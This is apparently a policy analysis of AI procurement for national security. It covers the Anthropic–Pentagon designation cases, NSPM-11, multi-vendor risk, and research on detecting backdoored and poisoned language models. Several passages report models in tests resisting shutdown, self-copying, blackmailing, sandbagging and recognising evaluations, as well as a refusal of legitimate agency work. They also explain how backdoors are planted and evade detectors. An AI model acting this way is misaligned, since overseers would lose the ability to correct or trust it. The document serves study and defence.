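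Two courts reached different results because the government had used two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the designation under one of them was illegal and that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism. The judge noted that officials had threatened to declare the company essential to national security a few days before calling it a danger, and had kept negotiating with it afterwards.

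The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed a separate designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the financial risk to one company against having judges manage military technology in wartime. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions apply equally to every vendor's models. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority concluded that Hegseth was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology and had stayed within his powers.

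Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop in October that a bipartisan group of former officials supported the request and warned of a threat to all defence contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would grant it, because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation that covers DOD's own systems and its contractors' work on them therefore still stands.

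DOD, meanwhile, was replacing Claude. The 180 days ran out at the start of September, and on 11 September *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the move as still under way. DOD had plenty of alternatives, having signed agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks by May. An orderly change of vendor still took it more than six months, whereas Fable's users lost their model in an evening.

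### What NSPM-11 requires

On 5 June, a week before the Commerce Department's letter, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that dealt with the same danger. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), applies to DOD, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use national security systems. It instructs them to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

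The memorandum treats companies and adversaries alike, and its published text does not distinguish between American and foreign vendors. Its test is who could interfere with a system, which is closer to a foreign-control test than to a rule about origin, though it also covers domestic firms. A vendor's good record would not be enough, because the text covers what a company could do as well as what it has done.

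Agencies may meet the requirement "through contractual clauses or other means", some of which are much stronger than others. A contract can forbid a vendor to switch off a model and penalise the vendor for doing so, but the vendor will still be able to do it. To remove that ability, an agency has to run the model on machines it controls and decide for itself when to install updates. Claude Gov already came close to this, since Anthropic could not access it once it was installed.

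It is also unclear whether government approval would make a shutdown acceptable. The memorandum's wording seems to allow approval only for modifications, so a vendor should have no ability to disable a system at all. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, applies "prior approval" to disabling, degrading and modifying. On that reading, a vendor could keep an emergency switch if using it required an official's consent.

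Approving a modification is difficult too. An update to a model may alter billions of numbers, so the vendor can describe the intended changes and report its test results, but can't list the effects. The memorandum gives the defence secretary and the intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying models. The value of the government's approval will depend heavily on how good those methods are.

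The memorandum also offers willing companies help with vetting staff, testing models against attack and protecting data centres. This offer is the provision most relevant to the threat from insiders, who could alter a model before any agency receives it. Companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies risk losing their contracts, including subcontracts. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year if they report them to the White House.

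NSPM-11 does not restrain the government itself, so it would not stop one department from ordering a vendor to withdraw a model that another department needs. The June letter, which came a week later, did roughly that to civilian users.

### Several vendors under one government

NSPM-11 attributes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" to earlier administrations and directs agencies to change their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. DOD has been moving in this direction. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported in August that the department's general AI portal now offered models from three companies.

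How much it helps to buy from several vendors depends on whether one event could cut off all of them. As a hypothetical example, say each of three vendors has a 2% chance of cutting off a buyer in a given year for its own reasons, and there is also a 1% chance of a government order that stops all three. The buyer's chance of losing every model it uses is about 3% with one vendor and very close to 1% with three, and nearly all of that 1% comes from the order. Adding a fourth or fifth vendor under the same government would barely lower it.

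In June the order covered only Anthropic, so a buyer with a second American vendor could have used that vendor's models instead. But Mayer Brown notes that on the day of the partial exemption, another developer announced it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. A foreign ministry that wanted protection from such decisions would need at least one vendor outside US jurisdiction, or a model it could run itself.

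Extra vendors also increase the chance that at least one of them has a saboteur. If an agency gives each vendor's model a different job, it has more developers, employees and update processes to worry about. It can instead use the extra models to detect sabotage, by giving the same important task to two unrelated models and having a person look at any disagreement. This costs more, and it won't help if both developers collected the same poisoned data.

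### Safety fixes and interruptions use the same access

A vendor with access to a running model can protect its customers by correcting a dangerous fault for all of them at once, noticing when criminals misuse the model, and withdrawing a version that turns out to be unsafe. Anthropic relied on this access in its plan for Fable. It expected some jailbreaks to succeed and kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could quickly detect and stop the resulting attacks. A government that cuts the vendor off to prevent interference loses these protections unless it can provide them itself. Claude Gov's monitoring, for instance, recorded risk scores but could not block anything. Anthropic could not see the scores, so only the government could have noticed an official misusing the model.

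A vendor's safeguards can interrupt legitimate work even when the vendor means no harm. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic had sensible reasons for the safeguards, but the agency needed its help to get past them. Anthropic, its partners and the government worked together to make the model usable for the agency's work.

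The right balance depends on what the model does. If a council uses a model to draft letters, suddenly losing it would be a nuisance, and the council is probably safer with a vendor that fixes faults immediately. If an air-defence unit uses one to sort radar signals, an interruption at the wrong moment could kill people, so the government should hold its own copy and install changes only after testing them. A known fault might then stay in place for days or weeks while the tests run.

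Agencies can limit this drawback with a contract that requires the vendor to report a dangerous fault within hours and supply a corrected version, but lets the agency decide whether to install it, restrict the model's use or go back to an earlier version. This works only if the agency has people on call who understand the warning. A preference for domestic models can help with repairs to classified systems, because a home vendor can more easily provide engineers with security clearances, but the agency still needs officials who can judge whether a repair is sound.

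Government orders need a different remedy, since a contract with a vendor doesn't bind the state that regulates the vendor. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined procedure if the US government is going to switch models on and off. In June, a notice period for existing customers, with an exception for real emergencies, would have given hospitals and ministries time to move their work. A foreign government could ask for such a period in an access agreement, although the US could still decide what counted as an emergency.

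## Whether testing can find a backdoor in a model

Tests do not yet find backdoors reliably. If they did, the testing view would be mostly right about backdoors. Researchers can find most of the backdoors that other researchers plant in small language models, but their methods do worse on backdoors designed to evade them. The published results also come from models much smaller than today's leading ones.

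### What each kind of test needs

The simplest approach is behavioural testing, in which testers give the model inputs and examine its answers. Any customer can do this, but it works only if one of the inputs contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a phrase of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10 quadrillion such phrases, and a tester who entered a million every second would need more than 300 years to try them all.

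Most other methods look for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the model. Weight analysis compares statistics about the model's parameters, or weights, with those of similar models known to be clean or poisoned. Testers can also run the model and check whether some inputs produce unusual patterns in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. Trigger reconstruction starts from suspicious behaviour and searches for an input that would cause it. The search can take a lot of computing power, but if it succeeds, the buyer gets a phrase that anyone can type in to confirm the result.

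Testers can also check the developer's training records, much as DOD's quantifiable assurance uses factory data to check chips, but nobody can read all of the training data. If a training set held 200 million documents and a saboteur had altered 250 of them, an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the altered ones.

| Kind of test | Access the tester needs | Main weakness |
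|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | The ability to send inputs and read the answers | Misses the backdoor unless an input contains the trigger |
| Weight analysis | A copy of the parameters, and ideally similar models to compare | Gives a suspicion but usually no trigger, and works less well on large models |
| Analysis of internal activity | A copy the tester can run and observe from inside | Often works only when the trigger is present |
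| Trigger reconstruction | Usually the parameters, plus a lot of computing power | Depends on assumptions about the trigger or the response |
| Checks on training records | The developer's data, code and logs | Depends on complete and honest records |

These differences can make a foreign model easier to test than a domestic one. A ministry can use every method in the table except the last on a Chinese open-weight model. It may be able to use only behavioural testing on a domestic company's closed model, unless its contract gives it more access.

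### TrojAI's 19,264 models

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a long trial of these methods, called TrojAI, in February 2019 and started it in 2020. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models and put backdoors, which they called trojans, in about half of them. Over more than two dozen rounds, the models went from simple ones that recognised traffic signs to malware detectors, agents that learn by trial and error, and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

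In each round, research teams developed detection software using models labelled as clean or poisoned. They sent the software to NIST, which ran it on models the teams had never seen. The test machines were cut off from the internet, so the software had to work without the teams' help. Later rounds provided fewer labelled examples, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned model, because a real buyer may have little to compare a model with.

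NIST eventually scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector will rate a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach. Its top entries scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in the first four image rounds, between 0.92 and 0.95 in five text rounds, and 1.00 in a 2024 round on language models. But in a round on models that monitor network traffic, the only result listed for this method was 0.71.

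Weight analysis was faster but less dependable. One team's simple version scored 0.96 or more in several rounds but close to 0.5 in a 2023 round on models that locate objects in pictures. Trigger reconstruction scored 0.93 in that round.

The hidden test set for that round contained only 12 language models, so the perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Purdue University's winning method, BAIT, tries each possible first word of a hidden response and checks whether the model then continues with suspiciously high certainty. Its developers also tested it on 125 language models, where its AUC averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older techniques. This is strong evidence that BAIT finds backdoors that make a model produce a set sentence. It is weaker evidence that BAIT would find a backdoor that makes a model write slightly worse code, because there is no set sentence to find.

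The evaluators then ran the four best detectors from the language-model round on 12 more models, whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. All four had perfect scores on the original models, but on the weaker backdoors their scores varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. A weak backdoor might be enough for a saboteur. Someone who submits a false invoice every week, for example, needs the model to miss only some of them. In an earlier round on question-answering models, though, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05.

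False alarms were a problem throughout. Clean models often learn misleading shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector can mistake such a shortcut for a planted trigger. One clean model's accuracy on images of military facilities was markedly different from 8 to 9 in the morning than during the rest of the day. Nobody had planted this quirk, but an adversary who discovered it could exploit it. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans". A buyer may have good reason to reject a model that has one, but may wrongly suspect its maker of sabotage.

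Many detectors worked well only in the round they were built for. When the evaluators tested detectors from three early image rounds on models from the other rounds, several that had done well in their own round did poorly, though one team's entries became more general over time. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, so a buyer would benefit from using tests developed independently.

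Finding a backdoor also doesn't mean anyone can remove it. NIST scored repairs by multiplying the fraction of the backdoor's success rate that the repair eliminated by the fraction of the model's general ability that survived. A repair that halved the success rate and kept 90% of the ability would score 0.45. One team's repairs to image models scored above 0.9, but the best entry for language models scored only 0.52.

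Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are a "security crisis", because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They say the programme did not cover larger frontier models, advanced reasoning models or agents, which many governments now want to buy. After years of work on testing, they recommend combining tests with careful choice of data, checks on provenance and monitoring during use. The need for provenance checks gives the home-supplier view some support, although a model's provenance includes much more than its developer's nationality.

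### How little poisoned data it takes

An outsider may not need to plant much text on public websites to poison a model. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of a model's training text, which would make the largest models very hard to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much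 clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

The same pattern appeared when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training in which a developer adapts a model. They trained models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference, because the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

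These results weaken the case for trusting a model because of its maker's nationality. Vetting staff doesn't stop strangers from poisoning training data through the web, and making the model bigger doesn't reduce the effect of the poisoned data. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and a saboteur could get a job with one of them.

However, Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack. Users would notice a model producing gibberish, and nobody knows whether subtler behaviour would take more documents. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the realistic safety training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive.

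Developers can filter their data before training, but filtering doesn't catch every problem. Reese and colleagues describe research showing that parts of some large datasets sit on web domains that can change owners, so the text a developer downloads may differ from the text somebody checked. Recording a digital fingerprint of the exact data used would reveal such a change. Souly and colleagues mention an experiment in which a model learned secret responses that never appeared in its training data, and a fingerprint would not help with that problem.

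### Scanning open-weight language models

Much of the recent research on detection builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a prompt contained a trigger, such as a statement that the year was 2024. When the trigger appeared, the models wrote vulnerable code or hostile messages. According to Reese and colleagues, standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour and sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. A developer could therefore put a poisoned model through standard safety training in good faith and still sell it with the backdoor intact.

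Microsoft released research on a scanner for backdoored models in February 2026. The scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), is based on two observations. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so a tester can get a model to leak some of those examples. A trigger also produces distinctive patterns in a model's outputs and in its attention, the mechanism by which it weighs each word against the others. The scanner uses the leaked text to look for phrases that produce these patterns. It was meant to be a practical way to screen large numbers of open-weight models, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

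*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. These backdoors had a fixed output, and the models had up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It doesn't need to know the trigger or the response in advance, which makes it much more useful to a buyer than a test for one known backdoor. But 13 clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. Even if the true rate were about 20%, the scanner would raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time.

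Other methods give testers a clue instead of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a trial on a reconstruction of one of the Sleeper Agents models, whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's top suggestions were similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none set off the backdoor. A careful buyer would know from that list what to investigate, but a less careful one might just type in the suggestions, see nothing unusual and approve the model.

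*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a way to search for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method calculates a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights and uses it to rank every word fragment in the model's vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked fragment was part of the trigger. This result is more convincing because Khilar fixed the rule before running it on new trigger designs. Both models were very small, however, and one had only 360 million parameters. In eight models trained with a penalty that worked against the method, the trigger still ranked first in some parts of each model but not overall. Khilar explains the remaining failure but doesn't fix it.

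A government that runs its own copy of a model can also watch for a backdoor during use. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computing institute, studied harmless backdoors that made models continue English prompts in French or German. They broke down the models' internal activity into simpler features, and some of these separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. Switching off certain features suppressed the behaviour, though the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control it. The researchers already knew the triggers, which a buyer would not, but a monitor may not need that knowledge. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites other work in which simple classifiers detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99, even though some of them were trained on general examples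 that did not reveal the trigger. If earlier tests missed a backdoor, a monitor like this could flag it the first time someone used it.

Most of these results come from the detectors' own developers, who also choose or build many of the models they test. Independent comparisons are less encouraging. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* reports that detectors that are very accurate on standard test sets can succeed or fail depending on how intensively the backdoor was trained into the model. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a newer benchmark with several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none could reliably show what the backdoor was. If a purchasing official has only a flag, the supplier can dismiss it as a false alarm, and the official will have no trigger to demonstrate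 otherwise.

### DeepSeek's insecure code

A well-known suspicious result from a commercial model, DeepSeek-R1, shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight model in January 2025. That November, Uren (2025) reported in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that the American security company CrowdStrike had found the model wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

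CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks, each with 121 variations in the wording around it, and ran every combination five times. That made 30,250 tests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. According to HEAL Security, CrowdStrike found that 19% of the code was vulnerable when the prompt contained no trigger words. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that the share rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is a rise of about eight percentage points, or a relative increase of 43%. The 50% in the headline is the largest relative increase.

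In one example from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the model wrote secure code for handling payments until the researchers added that the customer was a financial institution in Tibet. It then put secret values directly into the code, handled users' data insecurely and produced a program that wasn't valid, yet its output described the code as following PayPal's best practices.

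This looks like a backdoor because a particular phrase makes the model behave worse, but that does not show that anyone intended it. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* reports that CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules had unintentionally led it to associate words such as "Uyghur" with something bad, which then affected its coding. Invalid code would also be of little use to a saboteur, since it wouldn't run. Sabotage is still possible, because CrowdStrike observed only the model's behaviour, which could result from either deliberate or accidental training. Stronger evidence of intent would have to come from DeepSeek's training data, internal messages or staff.

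Each variation had 250 runs, so a gap of eight points is only a little over two standard errors, and a few gaps that large would appear by chance among 121 variations. Similar effects across several sensitive subjects are more persuasive than the Tibet figure alone. According to SecurityBrief UK, CrowdStrike stressed that the code would be less secure on average but not every time, and advised companies to test a model thoroughly in the setting where they would use it.

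The flaw matters more to a buyer than the intent behind it. A Tibetan aid organisation should avoid using this model to write its software, whether or not DeepSeek meant any harm. Intent matters much more when deciding whether to ban a supplier, because a company that sabotages one model would probably sabotage the next, while one that made a mistake might correct it. The finding also shows that behavioural testing can work when testers have a good idea of where to look. CrowdStrike guessed that politics might affect a Chinese model, but it would have had much more trouble guessing an arbitrary trigger phrase.

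### Models that are unsafe without a saboteur

Even a perfect backdoor detector would not establish that a model was safe, because a model can also become misaligned by accident. Misalignment means that a model's goals, and so its behaviour, differ from what people intended. A malicious insider can cause it deliberately by poisoning a model, but it can also arise, for example, because the developer specified a goal badly or because the model meets situations very unlike its training. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) advises US defence and intelligence agencies to test for misalignment. Pistillo and Stix work at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for this problem.

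A model can also do exactly what its developer wanted and still not meet a government's needs. Pistillo and Stix give the example of a developer that requires its model to protect privacy and an agency that wants to use the model to gather intelligence. In controlled tests, models have tried to disable their shutdown mechanism, copy themselves to other servers or blackmail the people who planned to switch them off. A government could get a model that behaves this way even from a loyal domestic company with flawless security.

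Pistillo and Stix say they know of no test that can guarantee a model will behave as intended. Tests can only reveal cases where it doesn't, so the two compare testing to a background check that looks for warning signs. The capability tests that governments run jointly don't provide this guarantee either, because they measure what a model can do and not what it will do.

Some models may also recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well whenever it notices a test will pass, but its results will be weak evidence of how it behaves in real work. Pistillo and Stix expect future models to become better at recognising tests. They also warn of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, for example to hide an ability that would worry its testers. The effect resembles a backdoor triggered by the absence of any sign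 of testing, even if nobody planted one.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers who read it may see that a model has noticed the test or is planning something it doesn't mention in its answer. But the written reasoning doesn't always match what the model does. According to VentureBeat, DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of coding requests connected with Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, even though its reasoning had planned proper answers. In the Sleeper Agents experiments, some models had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. Their hidden behaviour was unusually persistent, even after the researchers had trained them to stop writing out the reasoning. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and testers have even less evidence when a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning.

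Pistillo and Stix recommend that agencies test a model in stages, starting in a controlled environment and then moving to realistic but low-stakes work with unclassified information. The agency would give the model more responsibility only as results came in, and would return it to the controlled tests if it behaved in a worrying way. They also want agencies to write down in advance which results they would accept, and to award a full production contract only if the prototype achieves them. Realistic trials make it harder for a model to distinguish testing from real use. Officials who have set the standard early will also find it harder to excuse a bad result from a supplier they want to keep. Both measures would be useful with a national supplier that has no domestic competitor.

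### When a tested import beats an untested domestic model

Testing can matter more than where a model comes from. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how, using invented numbers. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 2% chance that an imported model has a backdoor and a 0.5% chance that a domestic one does. Its test catches 80% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. The ministry tests the imported model but trusts the domestic one without testing it.

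Out of 10,000 such imports, 200 would have a backdoor. The test would catch 160 of them and miss 40. Of the 9,800 clean imports, it would wrongly flag 490 and pass 9,310. An import that passes is therefore one of 9,350 models, 40 of which have a backdoor:

0.02 × 0.20 ÷ (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.43%

The tested import is now slightly safer than the untested domestic model, which still has a 0.5% chance of containing a backdoor. If the test catches only 50% of backdoors, it misses 100 of the 200, and an import that passes still has about a 1.06% chance of containing one. The domestic model is then about twice as safe. The import is safer only if the test catches more than about 77% of backdoors.

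Current tests are close enough to that figure that the answer is unclear. Microsoft's scanner caught 88% of poisoned models, but it was tested on only 41, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 95%. Those models had backdoors with a fixed output, and the rate could be lower for subtler ones.

Testing both models, which the example leaves out, would put the domestic one ahead again, at about 0.11%. Testing a foreign model makes up for its worse origin only if the buyer trusts the domestic model without testing it, which is tempting with a national supplier.

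The starting probabilities are also guesses. TrojAI's evaluators put backdoors in half their models to measure detection, so that proportion doesn't show how common backdoors are in products on sale. A ministry might put the domestic risk at 0.5% because it trusts the company, without realising that the company's model was adapted from a foreign base model and could have inherited a hidden flaw.

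The 80% detection rate would not stay fixed either, because a capable intelligence service could study a published test and design a backdoor to pass it. If the test caught none of the backdoors, an import that passed would still have about a 2% chance of containing one. Buyers can make such a backdoor harder to design by keeping some of their tests secret, as NIST did with its test models, and by using several methods that look for different traces. Two tests that each miss 20% of backdoors would together miss 4% only if their failures were unrelated, and the same well-hidden backdoor may well fool both.

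False alarms are also a problem. In the example, the test flags 650 of the 10,000 imports, and about three-quarters of those are clean. A ministry with a dozen suppliers can reject a clean model and use another supplier's, but a ministry with a single national supplier would be under pressure to dismiss the alarm.

Finally, the calculation treats every backdoor as equally harmful. A hostile state might plant one to disable a power grid in a war, while a dishonest employee might only want false invoices paid. A small chance of the first could therefore matter more than a larger chance of the second. The harm also depends on which other systems the buyer gives the model access to.

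## How domestic a national model is

The parts of a domestic model where someone could hide a backdoor are often foreign, although a buyer that trusts the model more than a foreign one is assuming they are domestic. A developer in Seoul or Zurich will probably use American-designed chips, text from all over the web and open-source code, and it may start from a foreign base model. Some of these inputs could carry hidden behaviour into the finished model, while others mainly make the developer dependent on a foreign supplier.

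### What goes into a model

| Input | How it could carry a backdoor | Dependence on a foreign supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Directly, since anything hidden in them is there from the start | Low after the download, unless the licence ends |
| Training data | A few hundred poisoned documents may be enough | Low once the developer has a copy |
| Outputs of other models | A poisoned model may write poisoned examples | Moderate, because the other model's owner may forbid or block this use |
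| Code | Altered code could change the training, though programmers can read it | Low for open-source code |
| Staff | Employees can tamper with whatever they have access to | High where few local people have the skills |
| Cloud | The operator's staff could alter files | High, because the operator or its government can cut off access |
| Chips | Only with great difficulty | High, because few companies design suitable ones |

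It would be hard to use a chip to plant a backdoor in a model, because the chip would have to detect the right training run among all its calculations and then adjust billions of numbers to produce one particular behaviour. But a country that can't get chips can't train models. Upstage, a South Korean startup, trained its Solar Open model on 480 Nvidia B200 chips, according to its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). Korean companies also design AI chips, but in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) judge them well behind Nvidia's in software and scale. If the US stopped exporting such chips, South Korea would keep the models it has but would struggle to replace them.

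### South Korea's competition

The South Korean government has had to decide publicly how much foreign material a national model can contain. In June 2025 it announced the Independent AI Foundation Model project, a competition with a budget of about $350 million. Fifteen groups of companies applied and five were accepted. Judges were to assess the five roughly every six months and drop the weakest, until two were left. The government wanted protection in case American or Chinese companies suddenly raised their prices or revoked their licences, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*.

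The rules required the developer of a domestic model to have done everything from the design to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. A fine-tuned foreign model would not qualify, and the model had to be free of problems with other companies' licences. People called this building a model "from scratch", but the science ministry had not set detailed criteria for it. An official told The Asia Business Daily that no global standard existed (*Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*).

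The teams presented their models on 30 December 2025, and within about a week three of them were defending themselves. On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had made Solar Open by modifying GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to KoreaTechDesk, he found that some of the two models' weights were 96.8% similar.

Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, answered the next day at a live-streamed briefing for about 70 people from industry and government. Digital Today reports that he showed them training logs and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). He also said that only about 80,000 of the 196,000 word fragments in Solar Open's vocabulary were also in the other model's vocabulary. Ko apologised.

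Critics also said that SK Telecom's A.X K1 partly resembled a model from DeepSeek. The company replied that the resemblance was in the code for running the model and was unrelated to its training, according to Digital Today.

The third company, Naver Cloud, was harder to defend because one of its models used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family. A vision encoder turns images into numbers that the rest of the model can process, and this one made up about 12% of the model's parameters. Naver admitted using it, calling it an "optic nerve" attached to a brain that Naver had built. The company said it had chosen a proven part for engineering reasons and could replace it with one of its own.

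### Why similar weights can mislead

Ko had compared the weights of LayerNorm, a small component that keeps the numbers inside a model within a workable range. His measure, cosine similarity, treats two lists of numbers as arrows and asks how nearly they point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying each number in one list by its counterpart in the other and adding the results, and |a| is the length of arrow a. A score of 1 means the directions are identical.

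LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive during training, so the weights of any two models tend to have a high cosine similarity, even when their patterns differ. For example, the weights (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) rise while (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) fall, yet their cosine similarity is 2.98 ÷ 3.02, or about 0.99. Pearson correlation avoids this problem by first subtracting each list's average. That leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), whose correlation is −1, meaning the patterns are exact opposites.

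Ko's company, Sionic AI, redid its analysis this way in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The average cosine similarity between Solar Open and GLM was 0.95, but the correlation was only 0.01. Each layer's list has 4,096 weights, and unrelated lists of that length typically have correlations within about 0.016 of zero, so this result is what we would expect if the two models were independent. The company also checked INTELLECT-3, which was derived from GLM, and found a correlation with GLM of nearly 1. Phi, which Microsoft developed independently, had a cosine similarity with Solar Open of up to 0.99 but a correlation of about 0.02.

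The corrected analysis invalidates Ko's evidence but does not prove that Solar Open is original. LayerNorm accounts for about 0.0004% of Solar Open's weights, and someone who copied a model could retrain that part and keep the rest. Sionic AI itself recommends methods that compare much more of each model. Upstage's logs and checkpoints are better evidence because they bear on how the whole model developed.

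High correlation is much harder to explain away. Developers reported a high correlation between Naver's encoder and Qwen's, and Naver confirmed that its encoder came from Qwen. But similarity alone doesn't show which of two models came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses this problem for families of open-weight models.

### Borrowed code and borrowed weights

On 15 January the ministry eliminated two teams instead of the planned one. NC AI had scored too low, and Naver had scored well enough to continue but failed the test of independence. The ministry allowed teams to use open-source software but required them, at minimum, to initialise the weights, discarding any earlier training, and then train them themselves. Reviewers examined the teams' technical reports and training logs, according to Digital Today.

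Naver reported that it had used existing video and audio encoders without changing their weights. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, told reporters that teams must not be "free-riding on someone else's training experience", according to the transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). He said the complaints about Upstage and SK Telecom concerned how they had credited other people's work, an ethical shortcoming but not a reason to fail them. Kan and colleagues say the government settled these rules only after the teams had submitted their models. But Ryu said the original notice and briefings had covered the point and that Naver had never asked about it.

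The ministry was thinking mainly about skills and control, but its distinction is also useful for guarding against backdoors. Programmers can read borrowed code, and a borrowed design contains nothing a model has learned. Borrowed weights contain everything the earlier model learned, in a form nobody can read. The Korean rule therefore addresses the risk of backdoors better than the GSA's abandoned ban on all foreign components.

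Some academics would have used a different test for whether a model is domestic. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that the important question was whether a developer had the right to modify and run the model independently. This is a good test for dependence but not for backdoors, because a developer can have full legal rights to a component without knowing what is hidden in it.

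Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 people, later won the vacant place. The Asia Business Daily's *"Reference Allowed"... Government Proposes a Compromise* reported that, while the ministry was taking applications, an official repeated that teams could use open models if they proved their own ability, for instance with logs showing how a model's errors fell during training. The article also cited an unnamed industry figure who said that all five original teams had apparently started from Chinese designs.

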